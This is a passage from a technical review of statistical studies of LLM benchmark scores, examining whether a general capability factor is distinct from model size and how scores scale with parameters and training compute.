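The paper defines the variance behind the 0.97 in two ways. One equation gives each contributor its own slope and uses the variance between those slopes. The other uses the variance between the slopes from the 500 item draws, minus an allowance for estimation error. The printed code matches the second definition. Its contributor term contains only a constant, and according to RDocumentation, which hosts an older version of the manual, a slope that varies by group would need a numeric predictor such as model size in that term. Without contributor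 slopes, the model can't estimate the variance between them, so the 0.97 almost certainly measures stability across sets of questions.

Changing the questions is a much milder test than changing the benchmark, the contributor and the architecture. Even a raw slope, with no de-noising, could pass it easily. Suppose the average item gains 11 points per tenfold increase in size, and the gains of individual items have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average slope over 60 random items would then have a standard deviation of $15/\sqrt{60} \approx 1.9$ points and a reliability of $11^2/(11^2 + 1.9^2) \approx 0.97$. The slope could still differ greatly between contributors.

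The published variance components also allow us to calculate how the reliability of the raw slope changes when fewer things vary.

| Slope | What varies | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, one benchmark | Benchmark, contributor, architecture, deployment type and their interactions | 0.53 |
| Raw, average of the same six benchmarks | Contributor, architecture, deployment type and their interactions | 0.69 |
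| Raw, averaged over all other conditions | Contributor only | 0.87 |
| General factor | Random sets of items from the same six benchmarks | 0.97 |

Much of the apparent improvement from 0.53 to 0.97 could come from moving down this table. Even if the 0.97 did describe variation between contributors, the right raw figure to set beside it would be 0.87. (The 0.87 is less certain than it looks, because it assumes that contributors' slopes are unrelated to their levels.)

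Hardy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two indices are "conceptually similar but not directly exchangeable". A fair test of de-noising would use the same source of variation for both. For example, they could calculate raw slopes on the same 500 sets of items or estimate how the slope of $g$ varies between contributors, but they report neither.

The 0.53 is a reason not to apply the average raw slope to one developer's models on one benchmark. The 0.97 means that someone who tested the same models on other questions from these six benchmarks would find nearly the same slope for $g$, so a few odd questions did not create the trend. We can infer little from it about whether another developer would get the same benefit from scale, or whether the slope would be similar on different benchmarks.

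### A simpler factor analysis

Federiakin analysed both versions of the leaderboard with data from 30 November 2024. His analysis is a partial check on the latent regression, because it uses a general factor but doesn't control for tuning, contributor or architecture. It also uses whole benchmark scores instead of individual items, so it can't separate a skill that only one benchmark tests from noise.

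Version 1 had 3,792 models and six older benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. A single factor fitted the data badly, with an RMSEA of 0.304. Federiakin treats anything above 0.08 as poor. He then allowed pairs of benchmarks to correlate beyond what the factor explained, each time adding the pair that most improved the fit. Two pairs reduced the RMSEA only to 0.209, and adding a third produced a negative variance, which is impossible. The factor scores for version 1 therefore come from a factor model that doesn't describe the data well.

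Version 2 worked better. Federiakin converted scores to log-odds and analysed them with and without the leaderboard's correction for guessing.

| Version 2 scores | RMSEA, one factor | Links added | Final RMSEA | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.134 | 5 | 0.057 | 0.58 |
| Corrected for guessing | 0.092 | 4 | 0.052 | 0.79 |

These final fits are good partly because he chose the links after looking at the same data. The links also differed between the two analyses. For example, MATH and MMLU-Pro stayed correlated on raw scores, but after the guessing correction a link between GPQA and MMLU-Pro replaced that one. The general factor was more consistent, since BBH and MMLU-Pro had by far the highest loadings in both analyses.

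The reported reliabilities probably understate how well the analysis measures the factor. Federiakin used a formula for the reliability of a simple sum of the six log-odds scores. MATH scores are very spread out on that scale and supply almost 90% of the residual variance in the sum. But factor scores give noisy benchmarks little weight. Their reliability would be about 0.97 to 0.98, based on his published estimates and ignoring the small residual correlations between benchmarks. Roughly nine-tenths of the information in the factor scores comes from BBH and MMLU-Pro, so his general factor is close to a weighted average of those two tests.

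In both versions, the factor scores rose with size and then levelled off, and in version 1 a few very large models with poor scores pulled the end of the fitted curve downwards. Federiakin interprets the levelling-off as a performance ceiling, most visible in the guessing-corrected factor scores. However, his plots show parameters on a linear axis, where a score that rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in size always appears to flatten. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters adds about 1.1 points per billion, while going from 10 to 100 billion adds only about 0.11. The levelling-off is therefore compatible with the constant slope in the latent regression, but doesn't confirm it.

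Federiakin himself notes that OpenAI's o3, then newly announced, showed that performance could still improve significantly.

### Changes in rank

De-noising changes the top of the leaderboard much more than the overall ranking. Hardy and colleagues compared the original ranking with one based on $g$ from the full regression. The Spearman correlation was 0.86, and Kendall's tau was 0.66, which means that about 83% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. But of the roughly 43 models originally in the top 1%, only one was still there after de-noising. Of the models in the lowest 1%, 64% stayed there.

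They take this as evidence that top positions are highly sensitive to ecosystem noise, but ordinary random noise wouldn't produce this pattern. Something systematic must have pushed the leading models down. If the two sets of scores followed a bivariate normal distribution with the same rank correlation, about half of the top 1% would stay there, or around 21 models instead of one.

Differences in how the benchmarks are weighted may explain why some models rank lower on the general factor $g$ than on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's average counts all six benchmarks equally, while $g$ gives more weight to those that correlate most with the rest. A model that reached the top through exceptional IFEval or MATH scores will tend to fall in a ranking by $g$. It may really be better at following instructions or solving competition problems, so its fall doesn't show that its original score was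 mostly noise.

The regression may also have changed the ranking directly, through the same shrinkage that affects the plotted trends. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model have the same tuning and contributor and give identical answers. If the estimate puts 85% of the weight on the answers and 15% on the regression's prediction, the larger model's estimated $g$ would still be about 0.16 higher. That difference could decide many places in the top 1%, where models are close together. Using size this way helps to estimate the average slope, but it makes the ranking of individual models questionable.

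Federiakin's results are consistent with this explanation, since those factor scores don't use size or tuning. On version 1, the top models stayed the same and the changes were mainly among average ones. On the raw version 2 scores, factor scores and leaderboard averages were almost linearly related, again with most of the disagreement in the middle. This isn't a direct test, because the factor model fitted version 1 poorly and the version 2 data ended months before the snapshot that Hardy and colleagues used. Ranking the same 4,281 models by $g$ from the bifactor model alone would show how much of the reordering comes from adding information about size, tuning and contributor.

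## Is the general factor a capability or a stand-in for model size?

Model size accounts for roughly half of the variance in the dominant factor behind one large set of leaderboard scores. The rest reflects whatever makes some models better than others of the same size across many tasks, so the factor is more than a stand-in for size. Whether the half that tracks size counts as capability depends on whether size causes capability, which correlations alone can't show.

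### The objection

Hardy and colleagues describe $g$ as a "size-related general factor" and treat its growth with size as a finding. Kearns argues that the analysis can guarantee such a finding in advance. A factor model uses only the scores, so if a leaderboard includes models of very different sizes, the factor it finds could simply be size. A researcher who labelled that factor general ability and fitted it against size would in effect be comparing size with itself.

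In earlier work, Burnell and colleagues found a comprehension factor that had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor whose correlation with parameter count was 0.54 across 577 models, or 0.62 when they compared ranks. These correlations fit two interpretations equally well. Kearns suspects that both factors are proxies for size, while Ilić and Gignac take theirs as a sign that larger models are more able, because more parameters let a model capture more complex patterns.

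### When is it right to control for size?

The case for calling $g$ an artefact needs three premises:

- Size raises scores on nearly every benchmark.
- A factor model that has no information about size will put this shared influence into its first factor.
- Size is a design choice, so a factor that reflects size doesn't measure a capability.

A general factor can reflect model size and still measure a capability. Few people would dispute that size raises most scores, or that a factor model picks up shared influences. But if extra parameters let a model learn more arithmetic and more history, then size increases ability, which in turn raises scores. In that case, even a perfect measure of ability would correlate with size.

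Removing the effect of size from benchmark scores would make a 70-billion-parameter model look no more able than a 7-billion-parameter model that is equally good for its size. Similarly, controlling for age in school tests shows which children are ahead for their age, but hides that most 15-year-olds know more maths than most 8-year-olds. Zhu removed the effect of release date from the scores of frontier models in much the same way, and acknowledges that this takes out real progress too. The adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, which includes zero.

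A better version of the objection holds even if size does cause ability. If $g$ adds no information about a model once we know its size, we don't need $g$ to explain anything. Unlike the original version, this one makes predictions. Benchmark scores should not correlate among models of equal size. Size should predict results on a new benchmark as well as scores on the other benchmarks do. Equally large models should differ only by chance or in skills specific to one benchmark.

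The dispute also depends on what it means to measure a capability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes three accounts from philosophical psychology. On the first, a measure is valid if it correlates with other things as a theory predicts, so a correlation between $g$ and size counts in favour of $g$ if the theory says that size should help. On the second, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions behind a particular interpretation or use of the scores. On the third and most demanding, the capability must exist and help cause the scores. Leaderboard correlations can't establish that, whether or not we control for size.

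### The structured capabilities model

Kearns tested the objection on 19 subtasks of BBH, which range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. Most subtasks have 250 questions. Kearns dropped 181 models with incomplete results, which left 4,395.

Let $B$ be the table of scores, with a row for each subtask and a column for each model. A pure factor model assumes

$$B = LF + E$$

where $F$ contains each model's level on each capability, $L$ contains the loadings, and $E$ is error specific to each subtask. Nothing in the equation explains where the capability levels come from. Principal component analysis uses

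$$B \approx WT$$

where $T$ contains the component scores and $W$ their weights. Without an error term, the quirks of individual subtasks can leak into the capability estimates.

The structured capabilities model adds a second equation:

$$B' = LF + E, \qquad F = w\log n + Z$$

Here $n$ is the list of parameter counts, $w$ is how much each capability grows with log size, and $Z$ is the part of each capability that size doesn't explain. In this model, size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, which also contain error. The latent regression that gave $g$ a slope of 1.05 has the same basic structure but also includes tuning and contributor.

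Kearns writes the model without $Z$. Read literally, this model makes every capability an exact multiple of log size, so several capabilities would reduce to one. The published fit statistics match a version that includes $Z$, so the omission is probably only notational.

$B'$ is a transformed version of the scores that undoes the S-shaped curve between ability and accuracy. Apart from scaling constants, it is

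$$B' = \log\frac{B - c}{1 - B}$$

where $c$ is the guessing rate. On a subtask with two options, moving from 52% to 55% adds 0.98 to the transformed score, while moving from 75% to 78% adds only 0.24. This corrects for the flat part of the curve near the guessing rate. It also magnifies noise there, and a 250-question score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points.

### Correlations at fixed size

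Log model size alone explains from 12% of the variance in scores on Web of Lies (logic puzzles about who is telling the truth) to 52% on Ruin Names (which tests humour through altered names). The average correlation between subtasks is 0.64. When Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicts and correlated what was left, the average fell to 0.48.

That drop looks small, but it understates the role of size. Suppose one factor explains a share $\lambda^2$ of the variance in every subtask, and size explains a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in the factor. Before removing size, the subtasks correlate at $\lambda^2$. Afterwards they correlate at

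$$\frac{\lambda^2(1-\rho^2)}{1-\lambda^2\rho^2}$$

The denominator is below 1 because removing size also shrinks each subtask's total variance. With $\lambda^2 = 0.64$, the formula gives:

| Share of the factor explained by size | Expected correlation at fixed size |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

The observed 0.48 implies size explains about 48% of the common factor. Kearns also compared the dominant factor with log size directly and got 47%. Both figures come from the same data, so they aren't independent evidence, but their agreement suggests the simple one-factor picture is roughly right.

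Kearns takes the 47% as a sign that the factor is a proxy for size, because it is close to the best fit between size and any single subtask. But if the factor were only size, size should fit it far better than it fits any single subtask, because combining 19 subtasks cancels most of their separate noise. Given the average correlation of 0.64 between subtasks, factor scores should have a reliability of about 0.97, so log size should in that case explain about 97% of their variance.

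A dominant dimension also remains after model size is removed. Its eigenvalue, the variance it captures out of a total of 19, fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% of the variance to 49%.

### Did the dominant factor disappear?

Kearns fitted the models with and without size, on both raw and transformed scores, using five factors each time.

| Scores | Size included? | RMSEA (lower is better) | Largest factors' shares of common variance |
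|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | 0.089 | not reported |
| Transformed | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor in the first row explains 72% of the common variance. In the structured capabilities model (last row), no factor explains more than 41%. Kearns concludes that including size shows the dominant factor to be "illusory". But the third row, which uses no information about size, has almost the same split. The transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size afterwards changed almost nothing.

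The split isn't good evidence against general ability either. Kearns's factors can correlate with each other, and the three largest all correlate with model size, with $R^2$ values of 0.38, 0.55 and 0.42. This shared link alone would make them correlate with each other at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. A hierarchical model could place a general factor above them.

Kearns interprets the three factors as separate capabilities. The first covers simple counting and parsing, the second covers reasoning steps and a feel for language (such as sarcasm), and the third covers tasks that require tracking many steps. Each factor starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before, so the factors partly sort the subtasks by how large a model needs to be to solve them. This sorting could reflect difficulty as much as distinct skills.

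Kearns's main statistical argument for including size is that it improves the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as a model makes the data more likely and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. On transformed scores, adding size lowered the AIC from 222,038 to 218,743. But AIC will improve whenever size is a useful predictor of the capabilities, and both sides accept that it is. For normally distributed data, the expected improvement in twice the log-likelihood is $-m\ln(1-R^2)$, where $m$ is the number of models and $R^2$ is the share of variance in log size that the scores can predict. The reported gain corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.53. This is evidence of a strong link between size and scores, but it doesn't favour the proxy reading over the view that size causes ability.

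The structured model lets size affect the 19 subtasks only through the five capabilities. RMSEA rises slightly under this restriction, meaning the fit is slightly worse, so size probably affects some subtasks in ways that the five capabilities don't capture.

### Predicting unseen subtasks

If $g$ adds no information beyond model size, a model's scores on other tasks shouldn't help predict its score on a new task once we know its size. Kearns held out each subtask in turn and estimated capabilities from the other 18. For the held-out subtask, he used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how capabilities translate into performance, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The table gives the average squared error on the transformed scale.

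| Predictor | Error, lowest 80% | Error, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |
| Principal components | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities | 0.86 | 1.16 |

Size alone predicted worse than both alternatives on all 19 subtasks. The last column probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting models by their score flattens the fitted line, more so for weak predictors. But even among the lowest 80%, the error from size alone is about twice as large. Other results clearly contain information that size doesn't.

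Zhu found the same on frontier models, whose developers mostly don't publish parameter counts. Release timing and scale explained 46% of the variance in held-out benchmarks of paid or agentic work, while a simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77%.

The evidence that structured capabilities predict better than principal components is much weaker. Structured capabilities had the lower error on 12 of 19 subtasks in the top 20%, and Kearns's test found no significant difference (p = 0.64). That test does not seem to account for both methods predicting the same subtasks. A paired comparison of the published errors is more sensitive, but the difference is still not significant ($t \approx 1.4$). About 70% of the average advantage comes from one subtask, Temporal Sequences.

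The comparison also changes several things at once. Kearns estimated the principal components from raw scores and the structured capabilities from transformed scores, and only the structured model had access to size. A pure factor model on transformed scores would have been a useful control, because the transformation strongly affected the factor structure.

### Models of the same size

An earlier model takes a more direct approach to differences between equally large models. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, also let size influence latent skills, which in turn determine benchmark scores. For a model from family $i$ with $s$ parameters and $t$ training tokens, the level of skill $k$ is

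$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_{ik} + \beta_{k1}\log s + \beta_{k2}\log t + \beta_{k3}\log s\log t$$

The slopes are the same for all families, but each family has its own intercept $\alpha_{ik}$, which measures how efficiently it turns resources into that skill. Two families can therefore differ in reasoning at the same model size and token count, perhaps because one has better data. In the structured capabilities model, $Z$ has a similar role but takes a separate value for each model.

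How much the intercepts matter seems to vary. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted their model to 12 leaderboard benchmarks and predicted the scores of a family's larger models after seeing only its smallest one. For some benchmarks, a single intercept for all families predicted about as well as separate ones, so knowing the family added little beyond size and tokens. By contrast, tuning changed instruction following much more than the differences in size and tokens did.

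Family intercepts don't necessarily support a general factor, because a family could be unusually good at reasoning and ordinary at everything else. For general ability to be more than size, the same models must be ahead of others of their size on many tasks. Kearns's correlation of 0.48 at fixed size suggests that they are, at least within BBH.

### One benchmark and one measure of size

All of Kearns's evidence comes from BBH, and the leaderboard scores every BBH subtask as multiple choice, by checking which answer letter the model gives the highest probability. A model that handles this format well will gain on many subtasks at once. Some of the correlation that remains at fixed size could therefore reflect the format, and holding out one subtask can't rule this out because it shares the format with the other 18. A stricter test would be to predict results on free-text or agentic benchmarks.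 Pseudo-replication also makes the estimates less certain than they would be with 4,395 independent rows.

The answer could depend on the choice of benchmarks. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), log size explained 81% of the variance in internal factual knowledge but only about 50% in linguistic competence. A factor built mostly from tests of remembered facts would probably track size much more closely than the one from BBH. The choice of benchmarks also affects the de-noised slope, because a $g$ drawn mostly from size-sensitive tests will tend to rise steeply with size.

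Kearns motivates the model by describing size as an upstream cause of capability, but is clear that an observational study can't establish causation. The thesis also measures scale only by parameter count. Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came from more training text, and controlling for parameters alone would leave an advantage like that in the part "not explained by size". Models trained on more text tend to improve on many tasks at once, which would keep subtasks correlated among models with equal parameter counts. So the half of the factor that size doesn't explain could still partly reflect another kind of scale.

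## Does the trend hold for training compute as well as parameter count?

Benchmark scores rise with training compute as well as with model size, and most of the rise is again in one general dimension. The relationship with compute is only moderately consistent, although compute should be the better predictor because it depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. In one study of 809 models, the slope is more than twice as steep among major developers' smaller models as among their larger ones, and some developers match others' performance with a small fraction of the compute.

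### Why size and compute give different slopes

Meta's open models Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are almost the same size, but Meta trained the first on about 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion. The formula $C = 6ND$ puts their training compute at $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ and $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations respectively, so Llama 3 8B used almost nine times as much. A fit against parameter count alone predicts nearly the same score for both models, so it cannot account for any sizeable difference between their actual scores.

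Leaving out tokens also changes the slope. Suppose that a score depends only on compute and rises by $b$ points for every tenfold increase. Since $\log C = \log 6 + \log N + \log D$, the score rises by $b$ for a tenfold increase in either parameters or tokens. An analyst who fits the score to $\log N$ alone will get an expected slope of

$$b\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\log N, \log D)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log N)}\right)$$

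The fraction is the slope from fitting log tokens against log size, so the result depends on how developers choose the amount of training text.

| How tokens vary with size | Fraction | Slope on size |
|---|---|---|
| Every model gets the same number of tokens | 0 | $b$ |
| Tokens grow in proportion to size (the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues) | 1 | $2b$ |
| Tokens halve when size quadruples | −0.5 | $0.5b$ |
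| Gopher and Chinchilla only | −1.1 | $-0.1b$ |

The slope for model size can therefore double or halve between two sets of models even if the effect of compute is the same in both. The de-noised slope of 1.05 that Hardy and colleagues found for general ability would correspond to 1.05 units per tenfold increase in compute if all the models were trained on the same number of tokens, but only about 0.5 if tokens grew in proportion to size.

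In the last row of the table, Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same compute, so performance also depends on how compute is split between parameters ($N$) and tokens ($D$). If the two have different slopes, $b_N$ and $b_D$, the slope on size alone is $b_N + b_D\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log N, \log D)/\mathrm{Var}(\log N)$. The slope on compute is then a mixture of $b_N$ and $b_D$ that also depends on how developers chose $N$ and $D$.

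### Observational scaling laws

Compute also buys more performance for some developers than for others. Ruan and colleagues designed observational scaling laws, which use existing public models instead of training new ones, to deal with this. They collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and ran PCA on them. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. They treat these components as capabilities. For a model $m$ from family $f$,

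$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

Here $S_m$ lists the model's capabilities, $E_m$ is its error rate on a new task, and $\sigma^{-1}$ converts that error rate to log-odds. Each family has its own starting level $\nu_f$ and its own rate $\theta_f$ of turning compute into capabilities. The second equation has no family terms, so it relies on the assumption that two models with the same capabilities will do equally well on the new task, whoever built them and however much compute they took.

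Within families, the first component rose linearly with log compute, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. This is weaker evidence for a straight line than it sounds, because with three evenly spaced sizes, any scores that rise overall and never fall from one size to the next give an $R^2$ of at least 0.75. The fit also doesn't show whether compute or size is the better predictor. If a developer trains every size on the same number of tokens, as Meta did with Llama 2, log compute equals log size plus a constant.

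To compare families, Ruan and colleagues convert capability into the amount of compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. For example, suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises the capability of Llama 2 models by 1 unit. A model 0.5 units above the Llama 2 line would then match a Llama 2 model trained with $10^{0.5} \approx 3.2$ times as much compute.

Ruan and colleagues tested the approach by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. In the default split, they fitted it to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and tested it on the other 30. On tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, the capability components predicted the stronger models' performance much better than raw compute did. Model size also predicted it poorly. They think compute probably did badly because it isn't comparable across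 model families.

However, this success was in predicting one test score from others, which requires a target model that has already been trained and benchmarked. Predicting a future model's scores from its compute budget still requires the first equation, with a slope and a starting level for its family.

### Sloth: separate effects for size and tokens

Sloth, a skill model by Maia Polo and colleagues, has an intercept for each model family and separate terms for log size, log tokens and their product. It reduces to a law based on compute alone when log size and log tokens have equal slopes and the product term is zero.

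The product term lets the benefit of size depend on the amount of training text. Maia Polo and colleagues included it partly because, on MMLU-Pro and BBH, scores barely rose with size in the Pythia family, which had little training data, but rose steeply in Qwen2, which had much more. Some of that contrast could be a floor effect, since weak models score close to the guessing rate at every size. Sloth accounts for guessing, but the plots that motivated the product term use raw scores.

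In their main test, which predicts a family's larger models from its smallest one, they compared several laws:

- compute alone, with one line for all families;
- compute, with a separate intercept for each family;
- principal components predicted from compute;
- size and tokens, fitted to each benchmark separately;
- Sloth, which links the benchmarks through a few shared skills.

Sloth often predicted better than the compute-based laws, and its errors were similar to or lower than those of the separate size-and-token fits. The single line fitted to all families usually predicted poorly, and the version with principal components often underestimated the larger models. Results were similar when the two smallest models of the family were available. This is decent evidence that total compute leaves out useful information, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the best version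 of Sloth also learns the shape of the curve between skill and score, while the compute-based laws use a fixed shape.

Maia Polo and colleagues also interpret the fitted skills, and find that reasoning depends mainly on model size and only a little on training tokens, while knowledge depends strongly on both. The family intercepts make the effect of tokens hard to estimate.

If every model in a family was trained on the same number of tokens, the family's intercept can absorb the whole effect of token count on that family's level. The estimate of that effect then depends on the families whose token counts differ between sizes.

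Sloth's recommended allocation for instruction following is a reason for caution. With $10^{21}$ operations, it is a model with 0.16 billion parameters trained on 1.04 trillion tokens, or about 6,500 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Sloth optimises a skill while Chinchilla optimises prediction loss, but a gap this large could also mean that the token slope picks up other differences between models.

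### The best scores at each level of compute

Average trends mix good and bad training recipes. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead ask how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of compute. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and ran about 2,400 new ones, on open models released up to March 2026. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that should have 98% of the models below it:

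$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + \exp(-(a + \beta z))}$$

Here $z$ is the log of the base model's training compute, $y_0$ is the floor, and $L$ is the distance from floor to ceiling. The fitting method penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up to the top of the data. At $10^{24}$ operations, the curve reaches 83% on IFEval, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

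Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because a single model's score can be misleading. One fine-tune of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, while the next best fine-tune of the same base model scored 36%. Leaked questions or overfitting to the test could explain the higher score, though they didn't investigate the cause.

To test whether the curves hold over time, the study split the leaderboard into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and checked each curve against models from the next period. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of later models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

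That is a lenient standard. The share can't exceed 100%, so even a curve that is far too high misses by only 2 points. A miss of 2 points in the other direction means twice as many models beat the curve as intended. The fitting penalty is a better measure because it also accounts for how far models are from the curve. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the penalty on later models was 21% lower for the compute curve than for a flat line that ignores compute. Even a perfect curve would incur some penalty, so this figure understates what compute adds.

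The curve for MATH Level 5 moved, as too many later models beat the earliest one for it to still hold. Among the newly tested models, the frontier advanced mainly at the high-compute end. In a separate fit based on size and release date, the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of the data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The gains at high compute and the gains at a fixed small size can both be true because a small model can be trained with a lot of compute. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, more than twice Gopher's total.

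Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to principal components of the six benchmarks. The first three components explained about 95% of the variance, but only the first rose clearly with compute, while the other two stayed almost flat. Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern with parameter count. The general factor rose clearly, and most of the specific factors barely changed. The two analyses use different methods and measures of scale, which makes their agreement useful, but both rely heavily on the same leaderboard.

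This seems to conflict with Ruan and colleagues' finding that the second and third components also generally followed log compute within families. But families can move in different directions on those components. One developer might use extra compute to train a model that is relatively strong at coding, while another trains one that is relatively strong at general knowledge. Each family would then show a linear trend with log compute, while the pooled trend stayed flat. The two studies also used different benchmarks.

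The curves have fewer independent data points than models, because all fine-tunes of a base model share the same compute figure. Llama 3 8B alone accounts for 633 entries across the four periods. A popular base model also attracts more skilled tuners, who can raise the top scores at its level of compute.

### Separating compute from developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate how much of the improvement in language models comes from compute and how much from better methods. They assembled MMLU-Pro scores and compute figures for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. Their regression is

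$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1 - y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is the score after correcting for guessing. The period effect $\delta_t$ captures progress shared by all developers, the developer effect $\nu_j$ captures a company's lasting advantage (its "secret sauce"), and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains for the individual model. Ten major developers have their own effects, and the rest fall into three groups by the average compute of their models.

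The slope $\beta_c$ is 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19. A model that scores 50% would on average reach 69% with ten times the compute, given the same developer and period. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.4 to 1.2, so the slope is clearly positive, but its size is uncertain.

| Models | Number | Slope (log-odds per tenfold increase in compute) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
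| All | 809 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Major developers, less compute than the median | 61 | 1.10 | 0.24 |
| Major developers, more compute than the median | 61 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

The gap between the last two rows is about 2.4 standard errors if we treat the estimates as independent. It could mean compute brings diminishing returns even after correcting for the ceiling in the scores. But noisy compute figures would also flatten the slope, and they are a bigger problem for the largest models. Developers often keep the size and training data of large proprietary models secret, so Mertens and colleagues took 16 models' figures from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes estimates.

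This matters for their main result, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds.

| Source of the change | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
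| Individual model | −1.3 |

(The contributions don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Compute grew by a factor of about 5,000, or 3.7 tenfold increases. At the average slope of 0.79, it would contribute about $3.7 \times 0.79 \approx 2.9$, but these models are among the largest in the data. With the slope of 0.47 for major developers' larger models, compute would contribute about 1.7, or roughly 70% of the rise. It would still be the largest source of improvement, but better methods could account for more of the rise.

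Without the models whose compute is estimated, the best late model is DeepSeek V3, at 73.2%, and compute contributes 1.5. The published table again gives the total rise as 2.5, but the two scores imply 1.8, so compute accounts for about 80% of the rise. The conclusion that compute drove most of the gain at the frontier therefore doesn't depend on the uncertain figure for GPT-4.5, though it still depends on the slope.

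Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between individual models account for 47%, and developers for about 14%. This is consistent with the frontier result, because the best models of the two periods differ greatly in compute, whereas many pairs of ordinary models differ little in compute and a lot in data, tuning or purpose.

### How large are the differences in efficiency?

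Mertens and colleagues convert each effect $\nu$ into an equivalent multiple of compute, $10^{\nu/\beta_c}$. Microsoft's effect of 1.41 makes its compute about 60 times as productive as that of small developers, while DeepSeek's 0.28 makes its compute 2.3 times as productive. Even among models from the same major developer, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

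These factors are very sensitive to the slope because it is in the denominator of an exponent. With Microsoft's effect held at 1.41, the factor would be 27 if the slope were one standard error higher and about 230 if it were one standard error lower. The ranking of developers is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

Some apparent efficiency also comes from compute that the formula leaves out. Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached 15% on MMLU-Pro with the least compute of any major developer's model. It took about $10^{21.4}$ operations, 50 times fewer than the first model to reach that score. For 4 billion parameters, this implies only about 100 billion training tokens. Nvidia made Minitron by pruning a larger model and retraining what was left, so the figure appears to omit the compute used to train the larger model. Small models trained on a stronger model's outputs similarly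 benefit from compute that isn't counted.

### Is compute steadier than size?

Compute is a better measure than parameter count when developers change how much text they train on. Llama 3 8B looks like an unexplained jump on a size chart, but much less so on a compute chart. The frontier results fit this. In the size-and-date regression by Zhang and colleagues, the effect of log size, in log-odds, rose over the period from 0.00 to 0.47 for the best MMLU-Pro scores and from 0.25 to 0.76 for the best MATH scores, but their compute curve for MMLU-Pro changed little from one period to the next.

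Mertens and colleagues also tested whether the average compute slope changed over time and found no significant difference. The slope was 0.64 in the first period and 0.80 in the last, but the standard error of the change was 0.19, so the data are compatible with no change or with a slope that nearly doubled.

Other evidence is less favourable to compute. Zhang and colleagues found that most patterns were similar when they refitted their curves with model size in place of compute. Base models trained with more compute also often scored lower than those trained with less. The curves for fine-tuned models rise much more consistently, but the fitted S-shape can't slope downwards, and the top scores from many fine-tunes vary less than the scores of single base models.

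Parameter count is easier to measure than training compute, because analysts must often estimate the token counts used to calculate compute, and noise in those estimates flattens the compute trend. So compute is probably the steadier predictor for models from different years with well-documented training, but parameter count can do as well when the models have similar token counts or when the compute figures are guesses. If parameter and token counts are both available, using them as separate predictors is better than using compute or parameter count alone.

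### Adding item-level error

None of the leaderboard fits to compute models the answers to individual questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, do so with a different kind of data, 6,612 checkpoints of language models tested on 37,682 questions from 10 benchmarks. Their law is

$$\theta_i \approx a \log C_i + b$$

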